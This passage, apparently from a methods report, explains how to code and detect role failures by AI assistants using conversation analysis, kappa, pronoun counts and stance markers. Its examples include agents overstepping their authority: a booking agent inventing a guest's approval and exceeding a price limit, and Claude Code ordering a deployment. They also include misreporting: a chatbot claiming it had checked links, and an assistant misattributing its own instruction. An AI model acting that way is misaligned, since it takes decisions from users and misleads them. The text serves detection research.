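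The response codes help to check whether a user has given permission. In Stivers's sample, 76 per cent of questions received an answer, 19 per cent some other response, and 5 per cent none. "Maybe", "probably" and "I don't know" count as responses but not as answers, so an assistant that asks "Shall I book it?" and treats any reply as approval will sometimes act without permission. Even "yes" is not always approval. Rossano points out that it signals agreement after an assessment, acceptance after an offer, and only confirmation after a request for confirmation. A guest who says "yes" to "So late checkout would suit you?" has confirmed a preference but not agreed to pay for late checkout.

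### Coding knowledge and the right to decide

A coder needs two codes for knowledge. Epistemic status is what the speaker is entitled to know, which the coder judges from the role record, the logs and the conversation. Epistemic stance is what the speaker claims to know, which the coder judges from the wording of the message. If the assistant tells the tenant "Your landlord has read the notice", its stance is certain, but its status depends on whether it had a read receipt. If it had only a record that the email was sent, it claimed knowledge it did not have, and the coder marks a mismatch.

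Stivers's coders made a related judgement when they recorded whether a question fell mainly within the listener's "domain of authority". In conversations among three or more people, 85 per cent of questions did. In one example, four friends are at dinner, and Patrick has just admitted that he looks at people's mouths, not their eyes, when he talks to them. Lisa asks whether he does this even with a girlfriend. She looks at her tortilla chip throughout, but only Patrick can answer, because only he has said he has the habit. The coder could work out whose domain it was from the earlier talk, without a theory of what anyone privately knew.

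The right to decide is harder to code with this scheme. Only 6 of Stivers's 328 questions were suggestions, offers or requests, and Rossano left out requests for physical actions. *A coding scheme for recruitment sequences in interaction*, by Floyd, Rossi and Enfield, comes closer. It covers how people get each other to do things, and studies of eight languages were based on it. But a clear request can still come from someone with no right to make it, so a coder of assistant logs also needs the role record.

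For each assistant turn, the coder can ask what decision is at stake, whether the turn proposes, announces or carries out that decision, and who has the authority to make it according to the record. "Shall I send it?" proposes, "I'll send it now" announces, and pressing the send button carries it out. An announcement can be acceptable, since the person with authority may have allowed it in advance. The coder then marks the turn "within authority", "beyond authority" or "undetermined".

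The pattern of questions over a whole conversation may also hint at a change of role. In one of Rossano's recordings, a young person asks a friend how to cook for a scout camp, and the friend acts as the expert, asking about conditions at the camp before giving instructions. Questions with words such as "what" and "where" made up 49 per cent of the total in that conversation, against 39 per cent in the whole collection. Yes/no questions made up 59 per cent of the total in Rossano's recordings, but only 15.4 per cent of teachers' questioning turns in a study of Italian classrooms that he uses for comparison. An assistant that starts to question a user like a doctor taking a history might show a similar change. However, one conversation about cooking is weak evidence, and a good assistant also asks more questions when it needs more information.

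### What the next turn shows

Analysts check their reading of a turn against the reply, a method they call the next-turn proof procedure. If someone says "It's cold in here" and the listener closes the window, the listener has treated the remark as a request. The analyst can then cite the listener's response in the transcript as evidence for that reading.

"I never said that" is evidence of the same kind. It shows that the user heard the assistant attribute a position to them and that they reject it. Users normally know best what they have said, so the reply is a strong sign of a role failure over whom the assistant speaks for. The coder should still check the log, because the user may have forgotten an instruction from last month. Similarly, "Who told you to do that?" points to a role failure over authority, and "You're not a doctor" points to one over capacity.

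Erdal (2025), in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, studied how users hold chatbots to account for factual errors. The conversations came from WildChat, a large public collection of exchanges between people and ChatGPT. Erdal searched it for users' statements that something was wrong and for runs of apologies from the chatbot, and found 24 conversations in which a user pursued a recognisable error over several turns. The thesis analyses extracts from six of them in detail and describes four things that users did:

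- They contradicted the chatbot with their own knowledge, which Erdal calls "counterinforming".
- They tested it by asking for information they already had.
- They suggested an explanation for the error and asked the chatbot to confirm it, for example by asking whether it had hallucinated or deceived them.
- They complained to it directly.

"I never said that" would be a counterinforming, although the errors in Erdal's collection concerned facts about the world and not the chatbot's role.

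The complaint in the thesis's title came from a user who wanted the driver page for an Acer laptop and kept getting wrong links. ChatGPT apologised and wrote that the link might have changed "since I last checked", although it had not checked anything. Erdal calls this "performative accountability", meaning that the chatbot's reply mirrors the user's demand for an explanation even though the model has no memory of why it produced the earlier answer. A coder should therefore use the user's objection as evidence and give little weight to the assistant's confession or denial. For example, Claude Code told Dwyer that he had written an instruction that it had written itself. Researchers have also built a four-layer scheme for coding how assistants reply to such challenges.

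Next-turn evidence is seriously incomplete because users often miss a failure or let it pass. Erdal selected conversations in which users pursued the error, so the 24 cases don't show how many users noticed nothing. Even among these users, one at first withheld the correction, and another didn't comment on a wrong answer to a test question. Okada collected conversations between non-expert users and a language model, and found that users often held mistaken beliefs about the system and seemed to expect it to know things it had no access to. Someone who believes that an assistant can see whether the landlord has opened an email has no reason to challenge it for claiming to know.

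Sometimes the other party has no reason to object. In the echoing study, for example, the dealer's agent made a sale because of the buyer's mistake. At other times no user is present, as when Claude Code wrote messages to itself during unattended training runs. An objection is a good reason to inspect a turn, but the lack of one is weak evidence that the turn was fine. To estimate how many failures users miss, a developer needs people to code a random sample of turns that nobody objected to.

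### The objection that codes strip away context

In 1993, Schegloff raised the best-known objection to counting in conversation analysis. He accepted that counting could be done but thought analysts usually did it too early. For example, he criticized measuring sociability by laughs per minute. People laugh in response to things, so laughs should be compared with the number of moments when laughter would have been relevant, and an analyst must already understand the conversation to identify those moments. The analyst also needs that understanding to interpret each laugh, since a laugh can show amusement in one place and embarrassment in another.

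The objection matters for measuring role failures. Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 messages, only 20 of which involve a decision that belongs to the user, and it makes 5 of those decisions itself. It fails in 0.5 per cent of all its messages but in 25 per cent of the messages where it could have failed in this way. A developer learns much more from the second figure about how the assistant treats decisions, but someone has to find the 20 messages first.

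Tanya Stivers replied to the wider charge in a 2015 article on whether coding is a heresy in conversation analysis. She granted that codes leave out much of what happens in an exchange. But she argued that researchers can use them to answer questions they can't answer from single cases, such as how common a practice is or whether it is associated with an outcome, as long as the categories come from close study of cases. Dingemanse and colleagues add that conversation analysts have always relied on how often and where things occur, and cite work by Schegloff himself. They see formal coding as making explicit what analysts already do when they group similar cases.

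Heinemann's Danish study illustrates both positions. Coding showed that 61 per cent of Danish yes/no questions were interrogatives, about twice the American share of 31 per cent. Since an interrogative can leave the answer entirely to the listener, Danes might be unusually respectful of what other people know. But people also use interrogatives to challenge each other, as one speaker did when another complained about how he made tea, so Danes might equally be less polite. Heinemann writes that the coding scheme cannot determine which explanation is right. It took counting to notice the difference, and explaining it means going back to the recordings. Similarly, a developer who finds that a new model doubles the number of flagged turns should read those turns before deciding that the model has become worse.

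### The dispute over epistemics

The code for epistemic status depends on John Heritage's work, which other sociologists have strongly criticised. In 2016 Michael Lynch, Douglas Macbeth and several colleagues published a group of articles against what they called the "Epistemic Program". Heritage had described differences in knowledge as an engine that drives conversation, with people talking until the difference disappears. His critics thought this placed an order behind the talk that only the analyst could see, whereas conversation analysis had always relied on what the participants make visible to each other. They also thought it reduced conversation to the transfer of information, and they reinterpreted some of Heritage's examples to show that the sequence of turns explained them well enough.

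Heritage and several other analysts argued in a 2018 reply that the critics had misrepresented the work, that participants openly attend to who knows what, and that analysts had studied this since the field's early years. In their view, epistemics adds to the analysis of sequences rather than replacing it. The two sides did not reach agreement.

The critics are right that it would be circular to decide that an assistant must have known something because it spoke with confidence. Stance and status could then never conflict, so the coder would never find a false claim to knowledge. A coder can avoid the worst of the problem, without taking a side, by first recording the stance from the wording and then establishing the status from other evidence, such as a log entry, the role record or an earlier remark. None of this evidence shows what a model learned in training, so the coder should often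 record the status as "undetermined" for general knowledge.

### Eight turns coded

The following invented exchange uses the hotel-booking record, with its $150 limit.

| Turn | What happens | Speaks for | Capacity | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The guest asks the agent to book a king room with Wi-Fi for the 25th | Herself | Customer | Her own decision |
| 2 | The agent asks the hotel what it has | Guest | Booking agent | Within |
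| 3 | The hotel offers a room at $145, or $160 with late checkout | Hotel | Hotel staff | Within |
| 4 | The agent passes on both offers and asks the guest which she would like | Guest, quoting the hotel | Booking agent | Within: it proposes |
| 5 | The agent writes "Late checkout, please" | **Speaks as the guest** | **Customer** | **Beyond: invents her approval** |
| 6 | The agent tells the hotel "We'll take it at $160" | Guest | Booking agent | **Beyond: over $150 without approval** |
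| 7 | The hotel confirms the booking | Hotel | Hotel staff | Within |
| 8 | The guest returns and writes "I never said that" | Herself | Customer | Her own decision |

The bold entries are the role failures. Turn 5 fails on all three questions. Turn 6 fails only on authority, since the agent speaks for the right party in the right capacity. The hotel's confirmation in turn 7 shows no sign of trouble because the hotel could not know what the guest had approved. The guest's reply in turn 8 does show trouble, but it comes three turns after the first failure, when the room is already booked. A coder who looked only at the turn right after each message would not connect that reply to the failure.

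Coders should code turns 5 and 6 before they read turn 8. Otherwise the objection will influence the codes, and the developer cannot later use it as independent evidence that the codes are right. Two careful coders might disagree about turn 6. One might flag it because the price is above $150. The other might pass it because they take turn 5 as the guest's answer, perhaps because the software has labelled turn 5 as a user message.

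### Measuring agreement between coders

To find out how often this happens, a developer can have two people code the same turns independently. Suppose that they code 100 of the assistant's turns and flag those that contain a role failure:

| | Second coder flags | Second coder passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder flags | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| First coder passes | 6 | 78 | 84 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

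They agree on 12 + 78 = 90 turns, or 90 per cent. But most turns are unproblematic, so two people who flagged turns at random would also agree much of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The first coder flags 16 per cent of turns and the second 18 per cent, so by chance they would both flag 0.16 × 0.18 = 0.029 of the turns and both pass 0.84 × 0.82 = 0.689. The expected chance agreement is the sum, 0.718. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

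kappa = (0.90 − 0.718) / (1 − 0.718) ≈ 0.65

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the second coder had passed every turn, the two coders would still have agreed on 84 per cent of turns, but kappa would have been 0.

Kappa should not be reported alone either. Of the 22 turns that at least one coder flagged, both flagged only 12, so a developer who trained a detector on one coder's flags would be training it on many judgements that the other coder disputes. A hundred turns is also a small sample, and a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for this kappa runs from 0.44 to 0.85. Kappa also depends on how common failures are. If both coders passed another 900 easy turns, kappa would rise to 0.70, although they would still disagree about the same 10 turns. It is therefore best to publish the whole table.

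For comparison, *DELICHESS* (Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues, 2026) reported agreement between annotators for a fairly simple scheme. Groups of two to five people discussed chess puzzles by text chat, and paid annotators gave each of 7,667 messages three labels. The first was what the message did, with nine options such as proposing an answer or asking for reasons. The second was its epistemic stance: hedged, unhedged, or no stance on the task. The third was whether the same kind of move would be useful from an AI agent helping the group. The annotators never saw the chessboard and were told to ignore whether the chess was any good, so they were judging only what a message did in the conversation.

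The researchers had 12 of the 107 dialogues coded a second time. Kappa was 0.923 for stance, 0.715 for what the message did, and 0.610 for usefulness. Agreement on stance was probably highest because the label depends on visible words. A message with "maybe" or "I think" is hedged, while a bare "4" is not. High agreement doesn't show that the coding rules make sense, though. The guidelines treat a question as a form of hedging, but one of their own examples labels "What did everyone choose?" as unhedged.

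The usefulness label comes closest to a judgement about role. A personal choice of answer, such as "4", counts as outside the agent's role because the choice belongs to the players. "Let's submit 4" is helpful at the right time, while "Let's just submit 4; no need to discuss" is harmful because it closes the discussion early. The two messages have the same labels for stance and for what they do, and differ only in the usefulness label. Annotators also agreed least on this label, which suggests that an agent's proper role is harder to judge consistently than wording. The figures are only a rough guide to the invented kappa of 0.65, since kappa also depends on the number of options and how often coders use each one.

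The researchers tested 14 candidates on a 34-message practice dialogue and hired the best 12. On their first attempt, these 12 had an average kappa with the reference labels of only 0.357 for usefulness and 0.570 for stance. After they saw the reference labels and revised their work, the averages rose to 0.842 and 0.894, but the researchers warn that these later figures show how well people respond to correction, not how well they agree independently. Most dialogues in the final corpus have only one annotator, so the second coding of 12 dialogues is the best available evidence of reliability. A team coding role failures would benefit from using a similar practice round and having a second annotator code a larger share of its conversations, especially those in which the assistant had to leave a decision to someone else.

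## Measuring pronouns and other function words

Coding messages by hand is slow, and a popular assistant produces far more of them than people can read, but a program can count the words in all of them. Function words, which are pronouns, articles, prepositions, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs, are good candidates for detecting roles. They reveal little about the topic. "I accept the offer", "you accept the offer" and "they accept the offer" could all be about the same offer, but a different party accepts it in each.

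*Language as a Marker of CEO Transition and Company Performance* (Kacewicz, 2013) reports that English has fewer than 500 function words, but that they make up about 55 per cent of what people say and write. People barely notice which ones they use, so psychologists treat them as evidence of things speakers don't deliberately express. This reasoning doesn't carry over to a language model, because a developer can instruct it to avoid "I". But the same short list of words appears in conversations about hotels, medicine and law, so a developer can use one word counter for all of them.

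### What "I", "you" and "we" reveal

"I" normally refers to whoever is speaking. Rehbein and Ruppenhofer (2022), in *Who's in, who's out?*, coded pronouns in German parliamentary speeches and used an automatic rule to label every "ich" ("I") as the speaker alone. The same rule would fail on an assistant's output, because the "I" in a letter drafted for a tenant is the tenant. A detector therefore has to separate drafts from the assistant's own messages before it counts pronouns. In the assistant's own messages, the words around "I" are more informative than the pronoun itself. An assistant that writes "I had that rash last year" is claiming to have a body, and one that writes "I'd prescribe" is claiming to act as a doctor.

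"You" refers to whoever the speaker is addressing, so a detector can't judge "I've found you a lovely room" without knowing who will receive the message. "You" can also mean people in general, as in "you can't cancel on the day".

English doesn't show whether "you" means one person or several, which matters when an assistant answers in a group chat. Stanovsky and Tamari (2019), in *Y'all should read this!*, trained BERT, an early language model, to tell the difference. They used tweets in which they had replaced "y'all" or "you guys" with a plain "you", and European Parliament sentences whose Spanish versions show whether "you" is singular or plural. When trained and tested on the same kind of text, the model was right 83 per cent of the time on tweets and 77 per cent on parliamentary text. When trained on one kind and tested on the other, it was right about 57 per cent of the time, and guessing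 would give 50. A pronoun detector tuned on one product's chats could fail just as badly on another's.

Some languages have a formal and a familiar "you", such as "Sie" and "du" in German. Brown and Gilman, in *The Pronouns of Power and Solidarity*, link the choice to power and solidarity. An assistant that switches from "Sie" to "du" may be moving from adviser to companion, or may only be copying the user's tone.

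"We" is the hardest of the three to code. It can mean the speaker and the listener ("Shall we talk tomorrow?"), or both of them and other people. It can also exclude the listener ("We're going to the cinema. What are your plans?"). Linguists call this distinction clusivity. Some languages have separate words for the inclusive and exclusive "we", but standard English and German do not, so a coder has to work out which is meant from the context.

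### Who belongs to "we" in the German parliament

Members of the German parliament can use "we" to mean different groups, such as their country or their party. Rehbein, Ruppenhofer and Bernauer (2021), in *Who is we?*, collected 36 speeches from 2017 to 2021, containing 1,163 uses of "we", "us" and "our". Two of the researchers sorted these into nine classes: the country, the parliament, the government, a party, a union of countries such as the EU, a committee, a social group such as pensioners, specific individuals, and people in general.

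The two coders agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.82. They agreed most on "we, the country" and "we, the party", and least on specific individuals, people in general and social groups. The classes also matched the speakers' positions, since members of the governing parties produced 166 of the 167 uses of "we" to mean the government. An opposition member who said "we have cut unemployment" on the government's behalf would have stood out, as a buyer's agent does when it says "we" for the seller.

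Automatic labelling worked poorly. A program that always chose the most common class for each word form was right 36.6 per cent of the time, and the best trained model reached only 51.8 per cent. To get more training data, the researchers wrote about 40 search patterns that labelled another 36,000 pronouns. A model scored 97.6 per cent on examples labelled by these patterns, but the extra data barely improved its results on the hand-coded speeches. A developer who finds role failures with keywords, and then tests a detector on the same keyword labels, could get a similarly misleading score.

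#### The 2022 scheme

Rehbein and Ruppenhofer then replaced the nine classes with three yes/no questions about whether the pronoun includes the speaker, the addressee, and anyone else. The answers give eight combinations, and a ninth label covers pronouns that refer to things. In their examples, "We must stand together" includes everyone, "We must approve the budget" includes the speaker and the other members of parliament, and "As Free Democrats, we…" leaves the addressee out. The questions don't mention German institutions, so coders can use them on other kinds of text. They also added singular pronouns and the words for "you" and "they", for a total of 2,876 pronouns in the same 36 speeches (3,126 sentences).

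Both researchers coded the plural pronouns in 13 of the speeches. Cohen's kappa was 0.93 for "we" and its forms and 0.90 for "you" and "they". One person coded the rest.

Agreement was high partly because the coders had fewer real choices. Every "we" they both coded fell into one of three combinations, and some hard distinctions had disappeared. For example, "we, the government" and "we, the party" now usually received the same label, since both leave out the addressee. But this explains only part of the improvement. Based on the 2021 paper's table of which classes the coders confused, merging the classes that the new scheme no longer separates would raise their raw agreement from about 86 to 90 per cent. In 2022 it was 96 per cent. The coders had also had practice, since they were the same two people working on the same speeches and had already discussed and settled every disagreement about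 "we". New coders would probably agree less often.

The researchers also warn that a coder's politics could affect how they interpret "we". If a chancellor says "We welcome all refugees", a supporter may hear "we, the country", while an opponent may hear "we, the government".

#### How well a program did

A version of BERT trained on the new labels classified 84.9 per cent of the pronouns correctly, which is also its micro F1 score here. Nearly half of the pronouns were easy because they were either "I" or a "you" that plainly meant the addressee. The model classified only 65.4 per cent of the uses of "wir" ("we") correctly.

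The result is also modest when the model only has to decide whether "we" includes the addressee. According to the paper's table of errors, the model was right for about 81 per cent of the pronouns that referred to the speaker and someone else, while always answering "yes" would have been right for 74 per cent. The model also missed about a third of the cases that excluded the addressee.

### Adapting the scheme to an assistant

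The 2022 scheme doesn't record which party "we" stands for, and a role detector needs that information. When the hotel-booking agent writes to the hotel, "We'd like late checkout" and "We look forward to welcoming you" get the same label because both use an exclusive "we". But "we" stands for the guest in the first line, which is proper, and for the hotel in the second, which is a failure. A coder could keep the yes/no questions, which are easy to agree on, but ask them about each party in the role record. The following invented lines show the result.

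| The agent's line | Whom "we" covers besides the agent | Does it fit the record? |
|---|---|---|
| To the hotel: "We need Wi-Fi" | The guest | Yes |
| To the hotel: "Can we agree on $145?" | The guest and the hotel | Yes |
| To the hotel: "We hope you enjoy your stay" | The hotel | No |
| To the guest: "We never sell your data" | The company that runs the agent | Only if the company lets it speak for them |
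| To the guest: "We all sleep badly in a strange bed" | People in general | Unclear |

The line about data would be normal from a shop's own assistant, which speaks for the shop, but an agent that works for the guest would be making a promise on behalf of a company that may never have approved it. The line about sleep could be a claim to be human or a figure of speech, which a model would easily pick up from human writing. "As humans, we need eight hours" is closer to a claim to be human. Coders need a rule for these cases, or they will disagree for the same reason the German coders disagreed about people in general.

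Developers can't assume the German accuracy figures will hold for chatbots. Parliamentary speeches are long and formal, and the speaker is always a person with a known party, whereas a chat message may be four words long.

### Pronouns and status

If pronouns vary with rank, a change in an assistant's pronouns might show that it has begun to speak as an authority. Kacewicz and colleagues looked for such a pattern among people in five studies, which Kacewicz summarises in her dissertation:

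- Groups of four made a decision together, with a leader whom the researchers had chosen at random.
- Pairs of people worked on a task.
- Pairs of people chatted to get to know each other.
- Nine people supplied their emails and reported the relative status of the people they wrote to.
- The researchers analysed 40 letters by soldiers who served under Saddam Hussein.

In all five studies, people of higher status used "I" less and "we" and "you" more. Kacewicz attributes this to people of higher rank paying more attention to others and people of lower rank paying more attention to themselves. In the groups whose leaders were chosen at random, the leaders' personalities are unlikely to explain the difference.

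*Academy Awards Speeches Reflect Social Status, Cinematic Roles, and Winning Expectations* (2018) reports part of the same pattern. Film directors, whom the paper treats as having higher status, referred to themselves less than actors did. Status may not be the only reason, because directors and actors also do different jobs and the actors told more stories. In *The language of power* (2023), Körner, Overbeck and colleagues still describe the published evidence on power and word use as "initial".

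These findings only weakly support a detector. They describe averages over many people and many words, and use of "I" varies for reasons other than rank. Kacewicz cites research that links frequent use of "I" to depression and also to narcissism, which doesn't suggest feeling low in rank. An assistant's rate of "I" may depend mostly on its training and its operator's style rules. Counts can also miss a change in who has authority. "Do you want to send it?" and "You have to send it" each contain one "you", but in the second the assistant makes the decision for the user.

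### Word matching and power

People tend to pick up function words from whoever they are talking to. *Echoes of Power* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues, 2011) tested whether they do this more when the other person has more power. The study counted eight classes of function words, such as articles and personal pronouns, in about 240,000 exchanges between Wikipedia editors and 50,000 between lawyers and justices at the US Supreme Court.

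For each class, they compared how often a reply contained such a word when the message before it (the prompt) did with how often replies contained one overall:

matching = P(reply has the word | prompt has it) − P(reply has it)

Suppose a customer's agent replies to 100 messages from a hotel. Of those messages, 40 contain "we", and 24 of the replies to those 40 also contain "we". Across all 100 replies, 36 contain "we". The matching score is 24/40 − 36/100 = 0.60 − 0.36 = 0.24, so the agent is more likely than usual to use "we" when replying to a message that contains it.

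The measure captures whether one person's use of a word triggers the other's, not whether they use it equally often. *Chameleons in imagined conversations* (2011) uses it instead of a correlation because a correlation would also count the cases where neither person uses the word.

The score also depends on how often the prompt has the word. In the example, the agent used "we" in 12 of its 60 replies to messages without the word, or 20 per cent. The score works out to the share of prompts without the word, multiplied by the difference between the two reply rates, which here is 0.60 × (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.24. If the hotel had said "we" in 80 of its 100 messages and the agent's two reply rates had stayed the same, the score would be 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08. If the hotel had said "we" every time, the score would be 0 whatever the agent did.

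#### What the study found

Wikipedia editors matched administrators' use of function words more than they matched other editors', and lawyers matched justices more than justices matched lawyers. Lawyers also matched more with justices who later voted against them, whom they had more need to persuade. Contrary to the theory, administrators matched other people more than ordinary editors did. But future administrators did this before their promotion too, and they matched less after it. The researchers concluded that both personality and power affect matching.

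The effects were too small to identify one person's status reliably. Given two people of different status, a program using only the matching scores picked the more powerful one 57.7 per cent of the time on Wikipedia and 70.4 per cent at the Supreme Court, where guessing would give 50. When trained in one setting and tested in the other, it was still right 55 to 57 per cent of the time. A program that used all the words was right 99.5 per cent of the time at the Supreme Court, since lawyers say things like "Your honor", but it did worse than guessing when tested in the other setting.

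#### The problem of length

A long message is more likely than a short one to contain any given kind of word. If people answer long messages with long replies, they will seem to match each other's words even if they match only in length. *Understanding confounding effects in linguistic coordination* (2014) points out that this effect would appear even for words whose second letter is "r". It reanalysed some earlier cases and found that length explained a significant part of the apparent matching in style.

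Xu, Cole and Reitter (2018), in *Not that much power*, applied this criticism to the Wikipedia and Supreme Court data. They used a statistical model to predict whether a reply would contain a word from a given class, based on how many words from that class were in the prompt and how powerful the prompt's writer was. At first, the Supreme Court data showed the expected stronger matching towards powerful people, with a coefficient of 0.078, but the Wikipedia data showed it for only 5 of 14 word classes. When they added prompt length to the model, the Supreme Court effect reversed, with a coefficient of −0.103, and the Wikipedia coefficient fell to 0.001, even though they had kept only the five most favourable classes.

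They suggest only tentatively that length produced the earlier result, and they don't deny that people adapt to those with power. But a developer who wants to use matching as a sign of deference should at least control for length. Assistants often write much longer messages than their users do, so the problem could be worse in chat logs.

### Could matching reveal echoing?

Matching probably wouldn't detect echoing well in single conversations, even though an echoing agent talks like its partner. In the echoing study, conversations where the agent echoed averaged fewer than ten turns, or about five replies from the customer's agent. With so few replies, one extra "we" can change the score a lot.

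Pooling many conversations would provide more data, but the formula still wouldn't measure which party the agent is speaking for. It subtracts the agent's usual rate of using a word, so an agent that said "we" for the hotel in every message would score 0. Ordinary bargaining can also produce a high score. If the hotel writes "We can offer $145" and the agent answers "We'll take it", both messages contain "we", even though each side is speaking for the right party.

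A more direct test is which side would normally write a given line. A developer could train a program on messages from agents that kept their roles, then flag any message from a customer's agent that reads more like a hotel's. The program should use all the words, not only function words, because "welcoming you" and "our guests" are as revealing in a hotel booking as "Your honor" is in court. The Supreme Court program failed in a new setting, so the developer would have to retrain this one for each kind of deal. It would also miss an agent that goes over its price limit while still writing like a customer.

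### When pronouns mislead

Ghostwritten and quoted passages are hard to separate from the assistant's own words. Quotation marks and formatting help, but assistants also paraphrase, and a draft may follow the assistant's opening sentence without a break.

"Let's" grammatically includes the listener, but often only by convention. When an assistant writes "Let's look at your code", the assistant will do the looking and nobody has to agree to anything, whereas "Let's accept the offer" proposes a real decision. "We" can also mislead, as when a doctor says "How are we feeling today?" but is asking only about the patient. An assistant that uses this phrase might sound like a doctor, but it might equally be copying a common expression.

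In Italian and many other languages, speakers often leave the pronoun out. Rehbein and Ruppenhofer give the example "Parliamo di problemi…" ("We are talking about problems…"), where only the verb ending shows that the subject is "we". A program has to analyse the verbs in such sentences, because a search for the Italian word for "we" would find nothing. In German, the difficulty is that "sie" can mean "she" or "they" and, with a capital letter, "you". The trained model labelled "sie" correctly 95 per cent of the time in parliamentary transcripts, which follow standard spelling. It would lose one of its best clues in chats where people type without capitals.

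English speakers also drop pronouns in short messages, and commands don't need them. A detector that relied on counting "I", "you" and "we" would have found none in "Yes, go ahead and send it", which the tenant's assistant wrote in her place, or in "Please deploy", which Claude Code wrote before it published Dwyer's article.

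## Measuring stance and claims of authority

"Please deploy" is an order that only someone with the right to decide should give. Programs can search for orders and for other phrases that people use to claim or give up authority, such as "I think", "may I" and "speaking as a nurse". Linguists study these phrases as part of stancetaking, which is how people judge things and place themselves in relation to each other. A detector that relies on these phrases can make mistakes, because an assistant's phrasing and its role can each change without the other.

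### The stance triangle

The linguist John Du Bois set out a widely used model of stance in "The stance triangle", a chapter of *Stancetaking in Discourse* (2007). In this model, a person who takes a stance evaluates something, positions themselves, and aligns with someone else. In *Taking a stance on emotion* (2012), Du Bois and Kärkkäinen describe these as parts of a single act, in which people position themselves by evaluating something and thereby align with the others in the conversation.

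Suppose the tenant's landlord wants to keep her deposit to pay for cleaning, and the tenant tells her assistant that this is outrageous. The assistant could reply in several ways.

| Reply | What it evaluates | How it positions the assistant | How far it aligns with the tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It does look steep" | The charge, as high | As someone with an ordinary opinion | Partly |
| "That clause is void" | The contract, as invalid | As someone who can judge the law | Strongly |
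| "The council's guide calls such charges unusual" | Nothing directly; it passes on the guide's judgement | As a messenger | Slightly |

Positioning is the part closest to conversational role. A coder can compare the third column with the capacity listed in the role record and flag a statement such as "That clause is void" if the assistant isn't supposed to give legal opinions.

Alignment is less useful for finding role failures, because agreeing with someone is different from working for them. Du Bois and Kärkkäinen also argue that alignment is a matter of degree, and that people adjust it subtly and often leave it ambiguous. A coder who has to choose between "agrees" and "disagrees" will miss some of these differences.

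### Stance as a position for or against

In much research on language models, "stance" means only whether a text is for or against something, and Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Stance Drift*. They asked each of nine models to write an argument on a debate topic from one of five assigned positions, ranging from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". The same model then read the argument, without access to the original instruction, and chose the position it expressed. Across 112 topics, no model recovered the original position more than 70 per cent of the time under the default settings. GPT-5.4 recovered "agree strongly" 99.6 per cent of the time but "agree" only 14.7 per cent.

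This matters when an assistant writes for someone else. If the tenant has mild doubts about a rent increase and her assistant drafts a flat refusal, the draft commits her to a position she doesn't hold. The experiment doesn't show how often drafts do this, because some of the errors may come from the model that reads the argument. A small, single-topic comparison with human readers suggested that both writing and reading contribute to the errors.

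A for-or-against label also doesn't record the assistant's role. "The increase is unfair" is labeled "against" whether the assistant is writing as the tenant, quoting her, or giving its own opinion.

### Markers of stance and authority

The table lists the main kinds of marker, with invented examples.

| Marker | Example | What it may indicate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "It might be an allergy" | A limited claim to knowledge | "You might want to leave now" is a polite order |
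| Evidential, which gives the source of a claim | "According to the hotel's website" | The speaker is passing on information | The assistant may never have opened the website |
| Directive | "Send this now" | A right to decide | Recipes consist mostly of directives |
| Permission request | "Shall I send it?" | The decision belongs to the listener | The assistant may answer its own question |
| Disclaimer | "I'm not a lawyer, but…" | The speaker lacks a capacity | Legal advice may follow |
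| Claim of capacity | "Speaking as a nurse…" | The speaker has a professional standing | It may be part of a story or a draft |

A detector also needs to record who used the marker. An assistant that asks "May I book it?" leaves the decision to the user, but a user who asks "May I go to bed now?" is treating the assistant as the one in charge.

In *Interactional Stancetaking in Online Forums* (2018), Kiesling, Pavalanathan and colleagues argued that existing measures of sentiment, formality and politeness each capture only some of the relationships between people in a conversation. They coded stance in whole conversations, annotating 68 Reddit discussion threads on three scales: affect (how positive or negative the writer is), investment (how strongly the writer commits to the claim), and alignment with the other writers. A program that only counted words predicted the ratings with moderate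 accuracy. Some of the same researchers had earlier built a list of stance markers, which they describe in *A Multidimensional Lexicon for Interpersonal Stancetaking* (2017).

These scales would help a coder describe how an assistant talks, but not judge whether it is entitled to talk that way. "Take two tablets tonight" shows high investment whether a doctor or a chatbot says it. People on forums also mostly speak for themselves, so the scales don't record whom a message commits to a position.

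#### Counting "I think"

Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, tested how well phrases such as "I think" reveal whether a model is giving an opinion. They wrote or collected 104 questions, ranging from facts of chemistry to matters of taste, and worded each one in five ways. One wording asked what experts generally hold, and another asked for the model's "personal position". They gave all 520 prompts to each of eight models and measured the answers in two ways:

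self-attribution = phrases crediting the model / (phrases crediting the model + phrases crediting others)

stance density = sentences giving the model's own view / (sentences giving its own view + sentences reporting facts or other people's views)

A program computed self-attribution from lists of phrases such as "in my view" and "experts argue". For stance density, two LLM judges labelled every sentence, and the researchers counted only sentences that both judges labelled the same way. For example, the invented answer "The deposit is $500. That is far too much." contains no phrase from either list, so its self-attribution is undefined. Its stance density is 0.5 because one of its two sentences gives an opinion.

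The measures often gave different results. When the prompt simply asked for the model's "take", most models scored close to zero on self-attribution but between 0.27 and 0.48 on stance density, because they gave opinions without labelling them as opinions. The measures could also change by different amounts. When the prompt asked for a personal position instead of the experts' view, self-attribution rose by similar amounts for Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.47) and the reasoning model Qwen3-Next-80B (0.44), but stance density rose by only 0.09 for Gemini and by 0.23 for Qwen.

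Across the eight models, larger rises in self-attribution phrases usually went with larger rises in stance density (rank correlation 0.95). A developer might therefore use phrase counts to compare models roughly, but not to decide whether a particular answer claims authority. Stance density also has a weakness, because nobody compared the judges' labels with labels from people.

Users could also draw opinions out of the models without asking for a personal position. A wording that called the answer "fairly clear-cut" and asked whether the model agreed produced nearly as much stance as the request for a personal position, and for three models it produced more.

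### How models respond when users challenge them

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examines how models respond when users challenge their answers. It defines epistemic authority as a claim to knowledge, competence or the right to advise, so the term covers both what a speaker knows and part of what a speaker may do. In each test, a user asked a question, the model answered, the user challenged the answer, and the model replied. The researchers drew on conversation analysis to distinguish six kinds of challenge.

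| Challenge | What it disputes | Example | Questions it was used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correction | Whether the claim is true | "That's completely false." | Facts |
| Evidence or source | The grounds for the claim | "That's baseless." | All |
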